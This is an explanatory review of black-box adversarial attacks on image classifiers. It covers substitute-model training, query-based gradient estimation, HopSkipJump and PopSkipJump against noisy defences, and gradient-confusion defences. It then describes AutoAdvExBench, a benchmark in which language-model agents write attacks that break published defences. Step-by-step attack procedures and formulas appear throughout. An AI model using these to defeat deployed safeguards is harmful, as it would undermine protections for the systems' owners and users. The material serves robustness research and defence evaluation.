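In the transfer test on diffusion purifiers, the attacker did not know the purifier but had the classifier's weights. Someone attacking a commercial service usually has access to neither, because the model runs on the company's computers and returns only answers. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences published since 2018 against such attackers. White-box attacks had already broken several of them, including k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps only the largest totals in each layer. A defence broken this way could still be useful if it worked where the weights stay secret.

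### Why a white-box test is not enough

A defence that masks the model's gradient can do worse against an attacker without access to the model than against one with access. White-box tests nearly always follow the defended model's gradient, so they can fail when it is masked. An attacker without access can train a substitute model to reproduce the defended model's labels. The substitute doesn't copy the rounding, jumps or saturated units inside the defended model, so it has a usable gradient, and adversarial examples made with it often transfer.

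### Training a substitute on the defence's own answers

The attack comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, whose authors also used it on distilled networks. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), it succeeded 96.19% of the time against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. In the version that Mahmood and colleagues used, the attacker starts with some or all of the pictures that trained the defended model:

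1. Discard the original labels, submit every picture to the defended model and record the label it returns.
2. Train a substitute network on the pictures and these new labels.
3. Make a new picture from each old one, using the substitute's gradient, and add it to the collection.
4. Submit the new pictures for labelling, retrain the substitute and repeat.
5. Attack the finished substitute with an ordinary white-box method and submit the results to the defended model.

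The formula for step 3 is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ S(x))

where S(x) is the substitute's output for the label that the defended model gave x, and λ is 0.1. The new pictures lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly. Labels for them help it copy the defended model's decision boundaries, which matters more here than classifying well.

The collection doubles between rounds of training, so over four rounds 50,000 pictures grow to 400,000. Each picture requires a query. That is a lot of queries, but the attacker makes them only once and can then attack any number of pictures.

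Mahmood and colleagues call this attack adaptive because the substitute learns from the defence's outputs. The term is weaker here than in white-box work, since the attacker uses the same procedure against every defence and never studies how each one works. Mahmood and colleagues compared it with a pure transfer attack, which trains the substitute on the original labels without querying the defence, then submits the same adversarial examples to every defence.

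On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing in ten classes, an undefended network's accuracy was 35.1% under the pure attack and 11.1% under the adaptive attack. k-WTA's accuracy was 36.3% under the pure attack and 6.3% under the adaptive attack. Against seven of the nine defences, the adaptive attack's success rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than the pure attack's.

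Relabelling cannot explain the whole difference. An undefended network presumably gives nearly all its training pictures their original labels, so relabelling changes very little. Its accuracy still fell by 24 points. Much of the difference probably came from the extra pictures made in step 3, which the pure attack does not use.

### The nine defences and their scores

The undefended networks had 92.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93.56% on Fashion-MNIST. The L-infinity budgets were 0.05 and 0.1, or about 13 and 26 brightness levels. Mahmood and colleagues attacked the substitute with six methods, each in a targeted and an untargeted version, and scored every defence by

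improvement = accuracy with the defence − accuracy without it

under the same attack. Rejecting an adversarial example counts as a correct answer for defences that can do so.

The table shows results for the untargeted momentum method, an iterative attack that also uses the gradients of earlier steps. It was the strongest attack on the undefended networks, leaving them with 25.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST. The attacker has all the training pictures. Each cell gives the improvement, then the change in clean accuracy, both in percentage points.

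| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Zones (BUZz), 8 networks | Rejects a picture unless all its networks agree | +66.7, −17.1 | +80.9, −15.8 |
| The Odds are Odd | Adds noise to copies and checks how the logits shift | +31.9, −21.4 | +2.4, −18.1 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), 4 transforms | Applies a random chain of image transforms | +18.4, −17.7 | +27.3, −10.6 |
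| Feature Distillation | Uses JPEG with rounding steps chosen for neural networks | +13.8, −21.5 | −4.3, −8.2 |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the picture with two small networks | +8.4, −4.3 | +7.4, −0.5 |
| Distribution classifier | Resizes and pads copies at random, then classifies the spread of outputs | −1.0, −9.6 | −1.1, −0.9 |
| Error-correcting output codes | Gives each class a long codeword, which several networks predict | −3.0, −3.7 | +7.4, −1.4 |
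| Ensemble diversity | Trains three networks to differ in how they rank the wrong classes | −11.2, +1.5 | −0.7, +1.3 |
| k-WTA | Keeps only the largest totals in each layer | −12.4, −5.3 | −4.8, −0.5 |

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25 points under every attack. The exceptions were BUZz on both datasets, the Odds defence on CIFAR-10, and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST. All three lost a lot of clean accuracy.

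Most of the evidence for this result comes from the untargeted attacks, because targeted examples transfer poorly. The undefended CIFAR-10 network had 77.7% accuracy under the targeted momentum attack, so no defence could have improved on that by more than 22.3 points. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the substitute, the same network had about 99% accuracy.

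The attack was also fairly weak. The substitute had only four convolutional layers, whereas the CIFAR-10 target had 56. A white-box attack would have reduced the undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero. A better substitute might lower all the scores.

k-WTA did worse than no defence on both datasets. Its designers had claimed that it resists transfer attacks better than an ordinary network. Mahmood and colleagues argue that a new activation function should not help against a black-box attacker if the network still classifies clean pictures in nearly the same way. They attribute its slightly poorer results to the lower clean accuracy of their k-WTA network, which they built with different software. But a clean loss of 5.3 points does not obviously account for a drop of 12.4.

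The distribution classifier probably failed for a similar reason. It retrains only a small classifier that takes the network's outputs as input, and leaves the layers that process the picture unchanged. BaRT, by contrast, retrains the whole network on transformed pictures.

More transforms did not always make BaRT better. On Fashion-MNIST, six transforms gave an improvement of 30.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 15.4 points, while eight gave an improvement of 25.4 and reduced clean accuracy by 22.1. On CIFAR-10, ten transforms gave an improvement of 12.3 points and reduced clean accuracy by 44.1, to about 48%. The defence itself caused most of the remaining errors, since BaRT with ten transforms had only 58.1% accuracy under the almost harmless Carlini and Wagner attack, and the momentum attack lowered this to 38.2%. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose the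 transforms separately for each dataset.

### How good are Buffer Zones?

BUZz uses several networks, each of which applies a different fixed, secret transformation to its input and is trained on images transformed that way. An adversarial example succeeds only if all the networks give it the same wrong label. With eight networks, BUZz correctly handled 92.6% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. With two, it correctly handled 75.2% and reduced clean accuracy by only 7.7 points.

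Three of the four people who wrote the comparison, Mahmood, Nguyen and van Dijk, had also designed BUZz. Their earlier paper, *BUZz* (2019), gives almost the same figures for eight networks, 93% under the momentum attack and 76% on clean pictures. Its table also includes Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding, which scored 27%, compared with 28% for no defence.

The scoring favours defences that can reject pictures. A system that rejected everything would get a perfect score under attack, and only its clean accuracy would reveal the problem. The attack also favours BUZz, because the attacker discards every picture that the defence rejects, so the substitute is trained on less data and without any information about where the rejections begin. On BUZz with eight networks, the adaptive attack did no better than the pure one. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could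 do better by also training on the rejected pictures.

Carlini and colleagues accept secrets that the owner can change easily, but changing BUZz's secret transformations means retraining the networks.

### Attackers with less training data

Mahmood and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack with 75%, 50%, 25% and 1% of the training pictures. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under the untargeted momentum attack:

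| Attacker's share of the data | No defence | k-WTA | BaRT, 4 transforms | Odds | BUZz, 8 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% | 44.3% | 57.8% | 92.6% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% | 45.7% | 58.8% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% | 46.2% | 61.1% | 94.7% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% | 52.5% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 73.3% | 89.7% | 99.3% |

An attacker with only 500 pictures achieves little, even against the undefended network. With a quarter of the data, the attack is already much more effective against k-WTA than against the undefended network. BaRT does worse than no defence against the two attackers with the least data, because it causes more errors than it prevents.

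BUZz improves on the undefended network by 66.7 points against the strongest attacker but by only 20 against the weakest. Its accuracy is higher against the weakest attacker, but so is the undefended network's, which leaves less room for improvement. The improvement score is therefore useful for comparing defences under one attack, but not for comparing attackers.

Keeping the training data secret helps less when the task is easier. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker with 15,000 of the 60,000 training pictures cut the undefended network's accuracy to 13.5%, close to the 11.1% reached with all of them. With only 600 pictures, the attacker still cut it to 47.5%.

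### Attacks that use only queries

An attacker with no training data can work on one picture at a time by querying the model. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used the formula

gradient ≈ (1/(2nσ)) · Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

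where P is the probability of the class the attacker wants, each uᵢ is a random direction and σ sets the distance between the test points and the picture. This is the same kind of estimate as the one for k-WTA's smoothed loss. The attacker then takes a step of projected gradient descent with this estimate and starts again. Measuring every pixel value separately would take more than 500,000 queries per step for a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels. Random directions need far fewer, because a rough estimate is enough.

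They attacked an ImageNet network with a budget of 0.05, and each picture had to receive a randomly chosen wrong label:

| What the model returns | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Only the top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

When only labels are available, the attack submits many noisy copies of a picture and uses the share that get the target label in place of the probability, so each score takes many queries. One commercial service at the time charged $2.40 per thousand predictions. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $28 with access to all probabilities and $6,500 with labels alone. Ilyas and colleagues also carried out the first targeted attack on Google's commercial image classifier.

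Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made label-only attacks much cheaper. Like the Boundary Attack, theirs moves along the boundary from a misclassified picture towards the original, but it chooses its direction more carefully:

1. Search the straight line between the misclassified picture and the original, halving the interval each time, until the picture lies almost on the boundary.
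2. Submit many copies with small random shifts. Add up the shifts that give a wrong label and subtract those that give the right one. The total points away from the correct class, roughly at right angles to the boundary.
3. Take a step in that direction, then search the line to the original again. The new boundary point is usually closer to the original.

Each answer contains only a yes or a no, but a large number of them gives the direction of the gradient at the boundary.

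### Does a little noise stop them?

Mahmood and colleagues left query-only attacks out of their study because they expected even slight randomness to defeat such attacks. Their evidence included *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021). Byun and colleagues reported that adding a little random noise to every submitted picture neutralised most of eight leading query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with almost no loss of clean accuracy or speed.

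Adding random noise is a plausible defence, because a query attack compares the network's outputs for nearly identical pictures, and noise can easily hide such small differences. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the protection depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's random shifts. They fine-tuned the network on noisy pictures so that they could add more noise without losing accuracy on clean ones.

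The gradient formula above shows why the ratio matters. Let ν be the standard deviation of the defender's noise, and suppose that the probability changes almost linearly near the picture. To estimate the gradient as accurately as before, the attacker needs about

1 + ν²/(2σ²)

times as many queries. If ν is ten times σ, that is 51 times as many, and 11,550 queries become about 590,000. But an attacker who raises σ to match ν needs only 1.5 times as many. The attacker cannot raise σ indefinitely, because the linear approximation fails at larger distances.

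Label-only attacks are more fragile. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, changed a small share of a classifier's labels at random and measured the median change that each attack needed on MNIST (L2 distances, scaled for the size of the picture):

| Labels changed at random | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
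| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

One wrong answer in twenty made HopSkipJump's changes almost four times as large. The weak point is the line search, which cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the boundary lies 60% of the way along the line and the answer at the midpoint is wrong, the search continues in the wrong half. A search takes about 15 answers at the precision HopSkipJump uses on MNIST, so with 5% errors, all 15 are correct only 46% of the time. After a failed search, the random shifts in step 2 may all give the same label, which provides no information about the boundary.

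PopSkipJump replaces this search with one that accounts for errors. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, and estimates the curve's centre and steepness and the overall error rate. It sends each query to the point where the answer should be most informative. The attack then uses these estimates to calculate how many random shifts it needs to find the direction as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. If each yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability e, that number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.23 when e is 5% and 25 when e is 40%.

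PopSkipJump also uses much larger random shifts, which make the defender's noise matter less, as with score-based attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, on ordinary networks, HopSkipJump worked about equally well with shifts several orders of magnitude larger than the original ones.

They tested the attack on several randomised defences, including Gaussian noise, random cropping and resizing, and dropout. In each case, it found changes about as small as HopSkipJump found on the same network without randomness. At the highest noise levels it needed up to a million queries per picture, which took about a minute on MNIST and a few minutes on CIFAR-10 with the researchers' own graphics card. (To measure the changes, they used the true probabilities to move each final picture exactly onto the boundary. A real attacker would have to go slightly past it.)

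Small noise therefore stops attacks that assume exact answers, but it mainly raises the number of queries that an attacker who expects noise needs. That increase can matter if a service charges for queries or limits them, but it does not justify leaving query attacks out of a test of randomised defences.

### Misleading scores instead of random ones

Defenders have since tried other ways of disrupting queries. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes work in which randomising a network's hidden features gave better protection than randomising its input. But PopSkipJump overcame dropout, which also randomises hidden features. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random number before the model returns its scores, which makes the gradient harder to estimate. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) is designed to counter adaptive score-based attacks.

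In October 2026, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues argued in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that random defences cannot stop a determined attacker, who can average over the randomness or make more queries. Their defence alters the returned probabilities without using randomness. It misleads the attacker in the same way every time, so repeating a query gives no new information.

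Score-based attackers usually try to reduce the margin f, the gap between the two highest probabilities. The defence returns altered probabilities with a margin f̃, chosen to minimise

∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x)

When this product is negative, a small step that seems to reduce the margin actually increases it. The answers stay useful because the top label must stay the same and the total change to the probabilities must not exceed a fixed amount ξ.

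Javeri and colleagues report that the defence lowers the success rate of four leading query attacks and some adaptive ones, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and with three types of network, without reducing clean accuracy. Their claim that it provably slows attacks that estimate gradients goes further than their theorem, which shows that the defence raises an upper limit on how far such an attack can be from finishing after a given number of steps. A higher limit weakens the attacker's guarantee of fast progress but doesn't prove that progress will be slow.

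The limit on distortion could also help an attacker. The returned margin differs from the true one by at most ξ, so if two pictures' true margins differ by more than 2ξ, their returned margins are in the correct order. An attacker could use this by comparing pictures that are further apart, much as averaging over a wider area recovered the overall slope in k-WTA.

The defence also leaves every label unchanged, so HopSkipJump gets the same answers as it would from an undefended model, as does an attacker who trains a substitute on labels. Javeri and colleagues concentrate on score-based attacks because these usually need fewer queries and succeed more often. Their defence removes some of that advantage, but an attacker can still ignore the scores and make the extra queries.

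## Language-model agents that write the attacks

Human specialists devised nearly all the attacks described so far. They read a defence's paper and code, worked out what was blocking the gradient and wrote code to get around it. Tramèr and colleagues did this for thirteen defences whose designers had all already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) describes an attack on AI-Guardian, a defence presented that year at a leading security conference. GPT-4 wrote all the code from Carlini's instructions. The attack showed that the defended model was no more robust than an undefended one. GPT-4 at times turned vague instructions into code faster than Carlini could have, but Carlini still guided the attack.

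Two years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do the whole job. In their benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent (here, a language model that can run code and act on the results) receives a published defence and must produce adversarial examples that defeat it.

### How the benchmark chose its defences

Carlini and colleagues wanted the largest collection of working defences that anyone had studied in a single paper. They started with almost everything posted to a large preprint archive over ten years and narrowed it down:

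| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers | 612,495 |
| A simple text classifier picks out work on adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| GPT-4o picks out possible defences | 1,652 |
| The researchers keep clearly different defences with public code | 211 |
| The researchers get the code to run | 46 |

The 46 papers produced 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one implementation. The defences include defensive distillation, feature squeezing, the Barrage of Random Transforms, k-WTA and Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution ensemble. Carlini and colleagues kept only a few of the many variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would probably work on the others.

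Most of the 211 defences still did not run after a few hours' work, usually because the code needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. Some of the copies that did run may be poor versions of the originals. The benchmark's copy of the DISCO defence labels only 8.9% of clean pictures correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking a copy in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

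For comparison, Carlini and colleagues added 24 exercises from a self-study course that Google published in 2020. These are also defences from the research literature, but the course's designers had rewritten them to be as short and easy to analyse as possible. In the original research code, the few lines that matter may be scattered among a thousand others. Carlini and colleagues liken the exercises to "capture the flag" (CTF) challenges, puzzles that security specialists use for training.

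### What counts as a break

The agent may have the paper, the source code, a working version of the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return 1,000 altered images within the budget, which is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It can use any method to produce them. Giving the agent the paper did not help and sometimes made the results worse, because agents tended to get stuck before the description of the defence became useful.

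Carlini and colleagues prefer to report each defence's accuracy under attack. When they need a single number, they count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy, so a defence with 90% clean accuracy is broken below 45%. If an attack returns all the images unchanged, the average accuracy is 85.8%.

Under this rule, no agent could reach 100%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, kept just over half of its clean accuracy under a strong attack. The benchmark contains several later networks of this kind, including TRADES, MART and AWP, and the best agent attacks left these three with 57% to 62%. Failing to break them may be the right result. The gap between exercises and research code therefore probably reflects more than code quality, since a course has good reason to choose defences that its students can break.

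### Four stages, and where agents got stuck

When Carlini and colleagues simply asked a model for attack code, it broke nothing, even in eight attempts. Letting models run their code and correct it up to 30 times produced breaks of three defences. Agents designed for general programming did little better, so the researchers built one for this task. It works through four stages, with tools for reading and writing files, running code and checking whether a stage is complete:

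1. Make the defence run, so that it takes a picture as an array of numbers and returns class probabilities.
2. Make it differentiable, replacing any operation that blocks the gradient.
3. Try the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an iterative attack such as projected gradient descent.

Stages 2 and 3 are where a specialist would use BPDA or EOT. The table shows how many of the 51 research defences each model got through each stage:

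| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came at the first stage, before the defence's robustness mattered. Many defences alter the picture with complicated ordinary Python code, which is hard to rewrite as operations on arrays. With some randomised defences, the agent rejected a correct rewrite because its outputs did not exactly match the original's. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an old machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that it does not have.

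A failure at the third stage shows how an agent can produce a gradient that is useless but not zero. The defence contained an operation without a derivative, so the agent wrapped it in a block and wrote a gradient by hand, which returned the sum of the input pixels. BPDA also uses a handwritten gradient, but for most input transformations it passes the classifier's gradient back to the image unchanged.

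Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so this sum is positive. If every pixel receives it as its gradient, the fast gradient sign method raises every value by the full budget, which makes the picture slightly brighter. The attack would make the same change whatever the classifier had learned. A check for zero gradients would miss this problem, but the one-step attack fails, which is why the third stage is included.

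At the fourth stage, the remaining problem was obfuscated gradients, and Carlini and colleagues report that the agent never found the right remedy.

### A filter and a switching activation that fell

The agents did break some masked defences. One was SABRE, from 2024, which filters the frequencies in a picture and then reconstructs the picture. The agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced SABRE's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1%. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the same model reduced it only to 98.9%.

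Four of the models broke k-WTA, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, reducing its accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%. That is less impressive if the benchmark's copy had ordinary training, because the designers' own short attacks had already reduced such a network's accuracy to 13.1%. Tramèr and colleagues had also published their attack on k-WTA in 2020, so the models may have seen it in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that such exposure inflated the scores much, because even giving a model the published attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

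### The scores of 2025

The preprint appeared in March 2025. In the version published that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, and a stronger combination of agents.

| Attacker | Version | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | March | 75% | 13% |
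| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | March | 54% | 21% |
| At least one of the March agents | March | 83% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | July | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | July | 87% | 37% |

The third row pools the preprint's results for each defence across agents. Pooling raises the total because the agents broke different defences. Three of the research defences were broken only by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is approximate because the preprint reports 6 breaks in one place and 9 in another.

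Success on the exercises poorly predicted success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences.

The scores also depend on the software around the model. The reasoning models mostly did worse than the others, and adding advice from o3-mini after every five actions made Claude 3.5 Sonnet do worse too. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reasoning models need a substantially different agent design.

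Nobody appears to have published benchmark results for a newer model. The newest model in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the public viewer for the agents' logs, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the viewer is incomplete because it omits Opus 4. *Claudini* (2026) still quotes the preprint's figures of 75% and 21%, although its own agents used much newer models and devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. The 2025 scores therefore show what agents could do then, and give no reason to think that today's agents would fail on the same defences.

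### How cheap attacks could change reviewing

An attempt on one defence cost $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1. Attempting all 75 cost about $38 and $280 respectively, and took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card.

Language-model agents could make it affordable to attack defences that specialists never get round to. Researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once and look for a common flaw. Carlini and colleagues count just over thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective, while their own search found 211 defences with public code.

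Standard tests cannot fill this gap. RobustBench, the main leaderboard, normally accepts only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. These rules exclude most of the rounding, random and purifying defences in the preceding sections. The leaderboard also accepts adaptive attacks from outside, but someone still has to write them. *Claudini* argues that attacks devised by agents should become the minimum requirement for evaluating any defence.

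Designers could run an agent against their defence before submitting a paper, and reviewers could run another. A successful attack is easy to check even if nobody understands the agent's code. The reviewer measures how far each altered picture is from the original and runs the altered picture through the defence, with fresh random numbers if the defence uses any. Measuring the distance would have caught the coding error in the first evaluation of the multi-resolution ensemble, where the changes had grown far beyond the budget.

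Reviewing of this kind would need code that runs, which fewer than a quarter of the 211 papers supplied. If agents fail mostly because they can't get a defence to run, defences with clean, differentiable code will also look less robust than those with messy code. Conferences could avoid this by requiring a working version in a standard format, which would remove the first stage. Designers might also adjust a defence until one particular agent fails to break it. RobustBench's maintainers have a similar worry about defences adapted to AutoAttack.

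### When the agent fails

A failed automated attack is weak evidence of robustness, as three defences from earlier sections show. The last column gives the lowest accuracy to which human researchers reduced each defence, measured in their own tests rather than on the benchmark's copies of the defences.

| Defence | Clean accuracy in the benchmark | Best agent, March 2025 | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
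| k-WTA | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Multi-resolution ensemble | 85.2% | 83.7% | about 11% |
| DiffPure | 91.1% | no working attack | 42.75% |

If the agents' attacks were the only evidence, the multi-resolution ensemble would look like the most robust network ever built for CIFAR-10. The agents' results on SABRE could mislead in the same way. The benchmark includes three versions of SABRE. Agents reduced the accuracy of two of them to 3.1% and 18.6% but left the third at 99.2%, almost exactly its clean accuracy. An attack that barely changes accuracy is more likely to have malfunctioned than to have faced a perfect defence, since even the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network loses about a fifth of its accuracy under AutoAttack.

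How far the agent got also matters. If it never made the defence run, it has not tested the defence. If it obtained a gradient but the one-step attack failed, the gradient may be masked, and a person should look at it. A reviewer learns more from an iterative attack that runs properly, succeeds more often as the budget grows and still leaves much of the accuracy intact, though a better attack could lower the accuracy further.

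Some defences also take a long time to attack, even with the right code. The exact-gradient attack on DiffPure took about 18 minutes per picture, so the benchmark's 1,000 pictures would take twelve and a half days. An agent could write that attack for a few dollars and still report failure because it ran out of computing time.
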